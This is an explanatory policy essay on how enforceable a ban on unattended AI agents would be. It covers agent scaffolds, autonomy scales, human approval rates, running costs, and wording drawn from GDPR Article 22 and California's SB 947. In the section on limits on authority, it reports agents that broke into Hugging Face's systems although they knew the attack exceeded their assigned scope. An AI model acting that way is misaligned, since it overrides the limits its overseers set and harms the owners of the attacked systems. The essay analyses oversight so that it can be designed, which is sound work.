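# Banning fully autonomous AI agents: who a prohibition can bind when anyone can run one

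## What an unattended AI agent is and what a ban would forbid

An unattended AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take one action after another without a person approving or watching those actions as they happen. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an agent takes a broad goal from its user, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan by browsing websites, running code or editing documents. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes 2026 as the year such systems began to move into daily use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had already argued against building the most autonomous ones. That paper came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes free software for running them.

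A ban would turn that position into law. Its drafters would have to specify which conduct they forbid and who is responsible for it. Deciding who is responsible is hard because anyone with suitable hardware can download a capable model and the software to run it as an agent.

### The parts of an agent

An owner might tell an AI agent to keep a small online shop stocked. The agent's core is a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Given the shop's stock list, the model can produce the words "order forty more chargers", but no order is placed unless other software runs the model and acts on its output. This software is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It provides tools, which are functions it runs when the model's output contains a request for them, such as reading the stock count, searching a wholesaler's catalogue, placing an order and paying.

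Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a page in the manual of a free scaffold called smolagents, lists the other parts of an agent: a standing instruction that tells the model which tools exist and how to request them, a parser that picks the request out of the model's text, and a memory. The scaffold sends the memory to the model, the model returns its next action, and the scaffold executes that action and adds both the action and its result to the memory. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete. The manual writes the whole loop in five lines of code.

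None of those lines involves a person. A scaffold pauses for approval only if somebody has written a pause into it. Many commercial products include one, but the bare loop runs unattended by default.

The shop's scaffold may call a model on servers run by the model's developer, who then receives every request. Or the owner may use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and can then keep every request on their own machine. In the sample code for Hugging Face's *smolagents*, changing one line switches the agent between these arrangements and leaves the tools and the loop unchanged.

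Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run something close to the shop agent. With Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, it put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in its San Francisco office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's tools included notes, web search, a channel for talking to customers and control over prices. The agent lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop later turned a profit with newer models and more elaborate software, according to The Decoder, which still found deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

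### A scale of ceded control

Mitchell and colleagues adapted a scale from the makers of smolagents. It ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does, and includes a code snippet for each rank.

| Term | What the model determines | Code | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Human: how functions work. System: when they run |
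| Tool call | How functions run | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Human: what functions do. System: how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with which step | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Human: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

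A simple processor would write the shop's product descriptions, and a router would sort customers' messages into refunds and deliveries. A tool call would choose the wholesaler and the quantity for a single order. The restocking loop is a multi-step agent. On this scale, it would become fully autonomous if it could write and run a new program to buy from a supplier its owner had never connected it to.

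The paper argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. It supports this with value-by-value arguments and does not count accidents. It groups statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news under fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and judges how each fares as autonomy increases. For some values, such as efficiency and assistance to the user, it predicts that benefits will grow along with the risks, but for privacy, safety and security it predicts that only the risks will grow. The security argument is the most concrete. Up to the level of the multi-step agent, developers control the code that the system can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. Once a system writes its own code, it can open breaches that its developers did not foresee.

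They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people caught the error by checking one warning system against another. That is a good argument for human control as long as the humans really check, but they often don't. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automated systems wears away the skills needed to oversee them.

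Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the vendor running the study swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so the gap may well be smaller in ordinary work. Still, it seems that ceding control to an agent adds risk only to the extent that the person was exercising that control. A ban that only requires a person to approve an agent's requests could therefore change very little.

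The 2025 paper has almost nothing on enforcement. Its October 2025 revision ends by calling for wide adoption of agent levels, for technical and policy mechanisms of human control, and for methods of verifying that agents stay within set limits. It names no party to bind, no penalty and no inspector. For policy, it cites a 2024 workshop paper, *Chilling autonomy*, in which Cihon argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers tools to steer development towards agents that people can oversee.

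The scale also doesn't match the conduct that a ban on unattended agents would forbid. It defines full autonomy as the capacity for "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", whether or not anyone is watching. A restocking agent that spends money unsupervised for three months, but uses only the tools it started with, counts as a multi-step agent. A programming assistant that writes and runs code while its user checks every line matches the snippet for a fully autonomous agent. The default agent in smolagents, which Hugging Face describes as writing its tool calls in Python, very nearly matches that snippet too.

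### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead of the program. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. In the shop the roles would look like this:

- As an operator, the owner does the restocking and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to summarise a price list.
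- As a collaborator, the owner splits the work with the agent and can take over any task at any time.
- As a consultant, the owner gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and places the orders. There may be no way to take the controls directly.
- As an approver, the owner hears from the agent only when it needs something it cannot supply itself, such as a password or a signature on a large order.
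- As an observer, the owner can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

They mainly argue that this level is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this by describing one agent at all five levels, keeping its model, tools, computer and request the same and changing only how it deals with its user. A very capable agent can stop and ask before every action, while a weak one can run all day in the background, as in their example of an agent that has only a calculator and works through sums unsupervised.

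This is much closer to what a ban would need, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the five roles to classify agents that companies build in-house. The top level is still too narrow to define what is banned. It describes an agent whose user can intervene only by switching it off, whereas the typical shop owner could intervene in other ways but is asleep. An agent at the approver level is just as unattended between approvals. Feng and colleagues concede that an approver-level agent that needs only a single click to earn money on its own is about as risky as one that needs no click.

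Their definition of a user is also a problem because it includes other AI agents. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, the shopkeeping agent answered to an "AI CEO" that set goals and approved strategies, according to The Decoder. An agent with such a supervisor would have an approver on the Feng scale but no person watching it, so a ban has to specify that the approver must be a person.

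The proposed test also separates autonomy from capability less cleanly. An examiner first runs the agent without help and assigns the observer level if it completes enough of its tasks. If it fails, the examiner adds help step by step until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An incompetent agent that never pauses would fail the unaided run and receive a lower level, even though nobody was attending to it. That might be acceptable for grading products, but it seems backwards for a prohibition, because a regulator would particularly want to catch such an agent.

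People use "fully autonomous" so loosely that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) can repeat the judgement that no such agent is yet in operation. A ban on "fully autonomous" agents might cover nothing that exists, or much of the software on sale, depending on the definition. Agents do, however, run "unattended", meaning that they take successive actions that no person approves or watches as they happen.

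### Who sets the level

If autonomy is a setting, a legislature has to identify who sets it, and even within one company's product several parties can. Anthropic decided that from August 14, 2026 new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would by default replace approval requests with an automated check. A customer's administrator can impose a different default on the whole organisation or disable the automated mode. An individual user can change modes with a keystroke, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Users' choices also change with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users moved towards automatic approval, though they also interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

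Outside such a product the chain of actors is longer. Six stand behind the shop agent:

- The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. It can refuse requests that reach its own servers, but it has no such hold over a copy on somebody else's machine.
- The scaffold author, often a volunteer project, writes and publishes the loop. Free scaffolds such as smolagents and OpenClaw come from this part of the chain. The author can include a pause for approval, and a user who has the source code can take it out.
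- The deployer, here the shop's owner, sets the agent running and gives it a goal and credentials. Some bills call this party the "operator", which invites confusion with Feng's operator, the user who keeps the most control.
- The host rents out the computer on which the scaffold or the model runs.
- The payment service moves the shop's money to the wholesaler.
- The identity service runs the login system through which the agent acts in the shop's name.

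Payment and identity services are access points, which an agent must use to have an effect. A gatekeeper is a regulated firm that runs an access point and can refuse to let an agent use it.

One person can fill several of these roles. An owner who writes a short loop and runs a downloaded model on a home computer is the deployer, scaffold author and host. The developer's involvement ended when it released the weights. Of the six, only the payment and identity services still deal with this agent from outside, and neither can see the loop.

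Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. Any change to these could invalidate the certificate, so connecting the shop to a new wholesaler might require a new application. A company that sells agents to other businesses could have good reason to take part, but the owner with the homemade loop has none unless a wholesaler or a bank refuses to deal with uncertified agents.

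### Four tests of enforceability

A ban on unattended agents is enforceable to the extent that an authority can detect the conduct, attribute it to someone, and sanction them, all without burdening lawful users more than they can tolerate.

Detection is hard because the violation is a lack of human oversight. The wholesaler receives the same order whether or not the owner approved it. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents working through ordinary screens can act much as a human user would without setting off any warning system. Reading the scaffold's code helps somewhat, but Feng and colleagues point out that code does not show how the user and agent interact in practice. The code may pause for approval, for example, but the owner may click through without reading the request.

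An honest shop's order is easier to attribute because it comes from an account in the owner's name. Attribution gets harder when the account holder, the person who started the agent and the person who chose its settings are three different people, or when the account is under a false name.

Sanctions could cost a shop owner the business, and a cloud company has much more to lose. A volunteer who gave away a scaffold two years ago may be harder to sanction, since they may have no licence to revoke and may live in another country. Besides fines, a payment service can close the shop's account, which stops the agent's purchases through that account even if no court hears the case.

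How much a ban would burden lawful users depends on how many already rely on the conduct it forbids, and some do. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning. If a rule required a person to approve each action as it happens, Nuro would have to have staff approve actions overnight or give up the runs. If those staff did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop about one dangerous command in seven.

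## How little it takes to run a model unattended

A shop owner who wants a restocking agent to work through the night needs a model, a short program that runs it in a loop, and a timer. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents a working program in about 60 lines. An owner who doesn't want to write code can install a ready-made one with a single command.

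### The loop, step by step

Reduced to its logic, the program looks like this:

```
context = [instructions, tools, goal]
while True:
    reply = call_model(context)
    context.append(reply)
    action = find_tool_request(reply)
    if action is None: break
    if not person_approves(action): break
    result = execute(action)
    context.append(result)
```

The first line assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: standing instructions, definitions of the tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission, details of the user's computer, and the user's request. The shop's version would contain the owner's spending rules, a few tools, and the goal of keeping chargers in stock.

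The model's first reply might request the current stock count, and the scaffold would add "chargers: 3" to the context before calling the model again. The next reply might request a catalogue search, and the one after that an order for forty chargers. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include what has happened so far. The loop ends when a reply contains no request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message before the loop ends.

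Only the seventh line involves a person. It shows the order to the owner and waits for a yes. Without it, the other eight lines run exactly as before, and the agent is unattended unless somebody happens to be watching. The loop that Lieret and colleagues publish has no such line. It prints each action on the screen and executes it, so the same code runs attended or unattended depending on whether a programmer is reading the output.

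Errors don't require a person to step in either. If a command times out or a reply is garbled, Lieret and colleagues recommend adding the error message to the context so that the model can try something else. This makes the agent less likely to get stuck, but it also removes an occasion when someone might have checked what it was doing.

Large companies' products use the same loop with more settings around it. In Codex, the user can change the approval mode mid-conversation, and the scaffold then adds to the context a message describing the new permissions. Codex also confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin says the sandbox does not cover tools the user connects from elsewhere. A user who connected a payment tool would have to rely on whatever limits that tool's maker built in.

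Removing the approval line isn't quite enough for an agent that is supposed to run for months. When the loop ends, control returns to the user, and the agent does nothing until somebody sends another message. The timer restarts the loop so that nobody has to.

### From AutoGPT to ZeroClaw

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs published in 2023, introduced many people to the idea of giving a model a goal and letting it work through the steps in a loop. Since then, researchers have made scaffolds smaller, and volunteer projects have turned them into household software.

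A team at Princeton and Stanford built the smaller kind. In 2024 they released SWE-agent, a programming agent with specially designed tools and interfaces. A year later they released *mini-swe-agent*, explaining that models had improved so much that a useful agent no longer needed a lot of this. The new scaffold has one tool, the command line. Its core is about 100 lines of code, plus a little more to connect to a model and run commands. The team also maintains SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and reported in July 2025 that the small scaffold solved 65% of the problems in a human-checked set of 500. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, the figure rose to 74%. Tutorials such as O'Reilly's *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python* now teach a general audience to build similar agents.

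OpenClaw belongs to the household kind. Peter Steinberger and a community of contributors built it, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. According to the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, its code repository dates from 24 November 2025. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes messages through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. It can use models on developers' servers or on the owner's machine, so an owner who loses access to one developer's model can switch to another. Its tools run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox.

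OpenClaw also comes with the timer. Its documentation from April 2026 calls the scheduled wake-up a "heartbeat" and gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who log in through Anthropic. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer version in which setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes. At each check the model receives a short list of things to look into, and the scaffold either messages the owner or finishes silently. The owner can limit the hours, rewrite the instructions or delete the job. But if they accept the defaults, the agent wakes 48 times a day, including while they sleep. They may never have thought of this as deciding to run an agent unattended.

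OpenClaw spread quickly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Ecosyste.ms recorded 117,532 stars, which are users' bookmarks, on 30 January 2026, and by 17 April OpenClaw's own page showed 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks, which are copies under other accounts. Neither number measures how many agents are running, because people can star the project without installing it and install it without starring or forking it. The forks matter more for a ban because their holders can change them. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone modify the code and pass it on, so if the foundation added a pause for approval, the pause would bind only the people who chose to keep it.

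Lighter successors appeared within months. Ecosyste.ms dates ZeroClaw's repository to 13 February 2026 and recorded 4,498 stars three days later. ZeroClaw is a single program file that works with about twenty model providers, can run permanently in the background, and is available under either of two permissive licences. According to an earlier description, it needs less than 5 MB of memory and runs on a $10 circuit board, while the project's own comparison listed OpenClaw at more than 1 GB. Those figures cover only the scaffold. A capable model needs far more memory, so an agent on a $10 board has to call one running elsewhere.

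ZeroClaw's developers describe the scaffold as "fully autonomous", but by default it runs in a "supervised" mode that asks for approval of medium-risk actions and blocks high-risk ones. It also has a documented mode that skips these checks, intended for trusted development machines.

### What a day of unattended running costs

OpenClaw's half-hourly check makes it possible to put a rough price on an agent that mostly waits. Developers who sell access to a model usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, with one price for input and a higher one for output. The daily cost is then:

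wake-ups × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose each of the 48 wake-ups sends the model 20,000 tokens of context and gets 1,000 tokens back. Suppose also that one model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and a cheaper one costs $1 and $4. These are all assumptions, and the prices are round figures, not any developer's list prices. The first row of the table shows the result.

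| Each wake-up | Input tokens a day | Output tokens a day | Cost a day at $4 and $20 | Cost a day at $1 and $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 960,000 | 48,000 | $4.80 | $1.15 |
| Ten model calls | 13,920,000 | 480,000 | $65.28 | $15.84 |

The second row is for an agent that finds something to do each time. Its cost rises more than tenfold because every call resends the whole context, which keeps growing. If the first call sends *c* tokens and every step adds *g* more, *n* calls send *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With *c* = 20,000 and *g* = 2,000, ten calls send 290,000 tokens.

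Long tasks can become expensive because of the *n* squared term. Bolin acknowledges this problem in Codex and describes two remedies. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation, and the work then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The scaffold also replaces the context with a shorter version when it gets too long, which is called compaction. The table leaves out both remedies, so it probably overstates the busier agent's cost.

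It may still understate the cost of hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran open-weight models on 642 programming tasks and found that Kimi K3 used between 1.3 and 2.6 million tokens for each task it solved, depending on the scaffold, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.5 million or more. At $1 per million tokens, each solved task would cost between $1.30 and $3.70, and more if the higher price of output tokens is included.

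Even $65 a day might be worth paying for a shop. A few dollars a day for a mostly idle agent would hardly deter anyone with a commercial reason to run one, and an owner with a downloaded model and the hardware for it would pay for electricity instead of tokens. Cost begins to matter for someone who wants many agents at once. A thousand mostly idle agents would cost $4,800 a day at the higher prices and $1,152 at the lower, and their owner would run up a large bill with the model's supplier.

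### How much the scaffold adds

A simple loop is enough to run a model unattended, but the resulting agent may work badly. *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives a recipe for a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". If it takes a team of engineers to make such an agent dependable, far fewer people can run a dependable agent unattended than can copy the recipe, and a ban could concentrate on the companies that employ those engineers.

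Several studies bear on this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. Their results look contradictory at first:

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL leaderboard | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
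| GPT-5, medium reasoning | HAL leaderboard | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The first two rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. With the older model, the choice of scaffold changed the score by 20 points. With the newer one, a scaffold of about a hundred lines scored within a point of a much more elaborate system. Some of this narrowing may only reflect that higher scores leave less room for improvement. But the survey also shows that, with the same small scaffold, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. A user of this free scaffold could have gained those 24 points by switching to the newer model.

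The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports something similar in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It ran one version of its model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and describes performance as robust across them. DeepSeek has an interest in finding this about its own product, but the result is consistent with the survey's.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), however, collects cases where the scaffold made more difference than the model. In the HAL figures it cites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost half its score when it moved from SWE-Agent to a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 lost almost three quarters. The paper also reports a 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 between two other scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that a pre-registered comparison by Starace found differences of up to 28 points within a single model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

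So the scaffold can matter a lot, but good ones are available for free, including SWE-Agent and mini-SWE-agent. The survey concludes that a well-chosen interface matters more than the number of features, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* describes an agent at Vercel, a web-hosting company, whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from fifteen to two. Finding out which two tools to keep may take skilled people and many trials, but once someone publishes the answer under a permissive licence, anyone can copy it without that work.

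The choice of scaffold can affect token use more than success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens for each solved task in mini-swe-agent as in a scaffold with separate tools for reading, searching and editing, while GLM-5.3's use barely changed. Runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success for all three models in the study. A deployer could add a sentence to the instructions asking for such a test, though the comparison doesn't show that asking would have the same effect.

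### When the developer supplies the scaffold

The largest recent gap is in the last row of the table. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model and lets the model carry its own notes forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The adapter uses features designed by the model's developer that preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compact long conversations.

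These features made more difference than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast. OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

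A customer can make an agent much more reliable with as little work as it takes to write the loop, because the developer has done the engineering and offers it as a setting. But the developer keeps some control. Bolin says that OpenAI's servers return the compacted conversation with an encrypted part that preserves the model's understanding of what came before. A customer's scaffold can store the encrypted part and send it back, but that part works only with OpenAI's service. If OpenAI refused to serve a deployer, the deployer would lose both the model and its memory management. Someone with an open-weight model doesn't depend on such a service, but has to find or write a substitute and may get a weaker agent.

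It is hard to know how far the ARC-AGI-3 result carries over to ordinary work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked in different scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure has wide uncertainty. A regulator who tested a model in one scaffold could therefore learn a lot about how it would perform in other scaffolds on one kind of task, but very little on another kind.

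Of these tests, τ-bench is the closest to the shop, since it includes simulated retail customers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench and changed nothing else. The largest difference between scaffolds for the same model was 0.267, which is only four tasks, because each combination was tested on 15 tasks with one attempt at each. The study supports the view that scaffolds matter in customer service, but it is too small to give a good estimate of how much.

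These scores are for separate tasks, whereas the shop's agent has to handle 48 wake-ups a day for months. If each wake-up went right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, the agent would have about a 62% chance of getting through a day without an error and about a 3% chance of getting through a week. Many errors would be harmless, and the agent could correct some of them at the next check, but running unattended for months would still demand a lot of reliability from a short loop.

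Unreliability will hold back some deployers more than others. An owner who pays for every mistaken order has good reason to supervise the agent, improve it or switch it off. Someone using agents to send fraudulent messages can make money even if nearly all the messages fail, and may find the 60-line version good enough.

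## Writing a prohibition that an inspector can test

An inspector who visits the shop can read the agent's code, settings and logs, and can check which accounts it uses. Whether any of that proves a breach depends on how the legislature has worded the ban. A draft could describe the forbidden conduct in at least four ways:

- By architecture: nobody may run a system that executes new code written by a model.
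- By sequence length: nobody may let an agent take more than 20 actions in a row without a person intervening.
- By authority: nobody may give an unattended agent payment credentials, a login to a live system or the means to run code outside a sandbox.
- By decision type: nobody may make a decision that significantly affects a person solely by automated means.

A ban on unattended agents ought to cover these three cases:

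- A programmer turns off approvals and leaves a coding assistant changing a live website all afternoon.
- An agent at a delivery company proposes suspending couriers' accounts, and a clerk approves 500 suspensions an hour, about one every seven seconds, without reading them.
- The shop's agent orders from wholesalers, and another model approves each order.

The prohibition should not cover a nightly script that sends the day's sales to a model once and emails the summary to the owner. Nobody watches the script, but it isn't an agent because the model doesn't take successive actions.

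### Code that the agent writes

The architecture wording makes the top rank of Mitchell and colleagues' scale an offence. An inspector who has the scaffold can test for it fairly easily by checking whether the program passes the model's text to something that executes it. The logs will often contain the code that ran.

As an offence, though, it fails in the same way as the scale to separate agents that act unattended from those that don't. It covers the coding assistant even when a user approves every line, unless the draft adds "without a person's approval". Even with those words, it misses the agents at the shop and the delivery company, because both use fixed tools. A programmer wrote the tool that suspends couriers, and the model only fills in a name.

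There is also little difference between code and a tool request. The ban would probably cover the default smolagents agent, which writes its tool calls in Python, but not a similar agent that requested the same tools in another format, even if both did the same things.

### A limit on consecutive actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) proposes counting an agent's actions instead of examining how it works. He is mainly worried about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. He reasons that designers can exclude any single action that is obviously dangerous, and that a few permitted actions in a row are not much riskier than one. But he argues that nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of optimised actions will stay safe.

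He therefore suggests raising the limit one step at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take *T* actions in a row. He compares this with rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, where a good record at one scale is a reason to accept a somewhat larger scale.

A developer or deployer would submit three things to a regulator. The "action space" lists what the agent may do by itself, which for the shop might be reading the stock count, searching a catalogue and placing an order. The "autonomy limit" is the longest sequence of actions allowed before a person must intervene. The safety evidence records shorter sequences, including tests and past performance. The agent would count its own actions, stop at the limit, and could continue past it only under a person's careful supervision.

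The evidence could probably never cover "all" shorter sequences. An agent with four tools has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 tool calls, even before counting the inputs to each call, so a regulator would have to judge from a small sample.

An inspector can prove a breach by counting the logged actions between one human intervention and the next, but the count depends on what the rule treats as an action. Osogami would let the rule ignore internal reasoning and count only actions with outside effects. Even then, one instruction typed into a command line can do as much as fifty separate tool calls. He responds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe. That would seem to rule out mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is the command line, whatever limit the rule sets on the number of actions.

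The rule also has to define when a sequence ends. If each of OpenClaw's 48 daily wake-ups started a new count, an agent limited to 20 actions per count could take 960 a day with no person involved. If only a person could reset the count, the nightly script would break the limit on its 21st night, assuming its email counts as an action. A legislature could instead add runs together only when a later run uses the memory of an earlier one, but inspectors would then have to trace that memory. Osogami raises much the same objection to regulating by inference compute (the computation a model uses while running), since someone can store the results of one run and use them in another, but the objection applies to his own measure too.

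For agents that work together, Osogami would count their joint actions as a tree or graph. The actions of the shop's agent and the model that approves its orders would count toward one limit, and the model's approval would not reset the count because the rule requires a human's approval. He has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance. His proposal also doesn't address the delivery company's clerk, who resets the count with every click.

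### Limits on authority

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems without human approval or step-by-step direction. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, afterwards argued in Common Dreams that Congress should regulate the powers people give to agents, such as credentials, code execution, network access, the ability to deploy software and permission to spend money. He thinks these powers are easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can or cannot start a transaction.

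An inspector can check much of this before the agent acts. The shop's payment account should show whether the agent's key can spend money and how much, and a login system should show which parts of a network an account can reach. Neither check depends on knowing where the owner was while the agent was running.

The wording has to refer to what the model's output can make the program do. The nightly script holds a password for the owner's email account, but the model only returns a summary and cannot choose who receives it. A ban on any program that combines a model with a password would cover the script for no good reason.

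A bigger problem is that an agent may obtain powers it was not granted. The agents in the Hugging Face breach recognised that the attack was outside their assigned scope and carried it out anyway. An inspector who had read their permissions beforehand would presumably have found nothing that allowed it. Besides limits on credentials, Tsipursky asks for isolated environments, rate limits and reliable shutdown, and the breach suggests that a rule on authority needs these too. An inspector would then have to test whether the isolation holds, which is much harder than reading a list of permissions.

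The draft also covers only unattended agents, so the delivery company could argue that the rule doesn't apply because its clerk attends the agent. A legislature could remove that argument by capping the powers of every agent, attended or not. Nobody would then have to prove that a person was absent, but the cap would also restrict owners who check every order properly.

### "Solely" under European law

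Laws on automated decisions have already had to deal with people who approve whatever a computer recommends. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

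The prohibition exempts such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A human reviewer may therefore become involved only after the decision, which would be too late for a ban on unattended action.

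A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the lending decisions. The national court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The EU court held that the score is itself an automated decision when it plays "a determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the process, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation for a decision the bank had made, and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

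So the ruling broadens "decision" more than "solely". The court treated the score, which everyone agreed a machine had produced, as the decision. It did not find that bank staff approved refusals without reading them. At the delivery company, the agent's proposal to suspend a courier could likewise already be the decision, if suspension almost always followed. The case concerned a score passed from one company to another, so applying the ruling within a single company would extend it, but the worry about circumvention seems just as strong there.

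Article 22 wouldn't apply to the coding assistant or the shop's orders from wholesalers, because neither normally involves a decision about a person. It could cover a single model call that rejects a loan application, even though no agent is involved.

The wording of Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The wider GDPR reform was still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

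### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Shortly before the signing, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state banned employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss people.

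The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), treats an employer differently depending on how much it relies on the system:

| Reliance on the system | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Solely | Not make the disciplinary or termination decision this way |
| Primarily | Have a human corroborate the decision, and notify the employee in writing |
| Less than primarily | Neither of these |

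The line between the last two rows may cause the most trouble because the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could say the system's score was one factor among several. An earlier version avoided this problem by requiring review whenever an employer used a system's output "to assist" in the decision, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. That trigger would have been easier to prove, but it would also have required review when the system played only a small part.

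To corroborate a decision, the human must use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, evaluations or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

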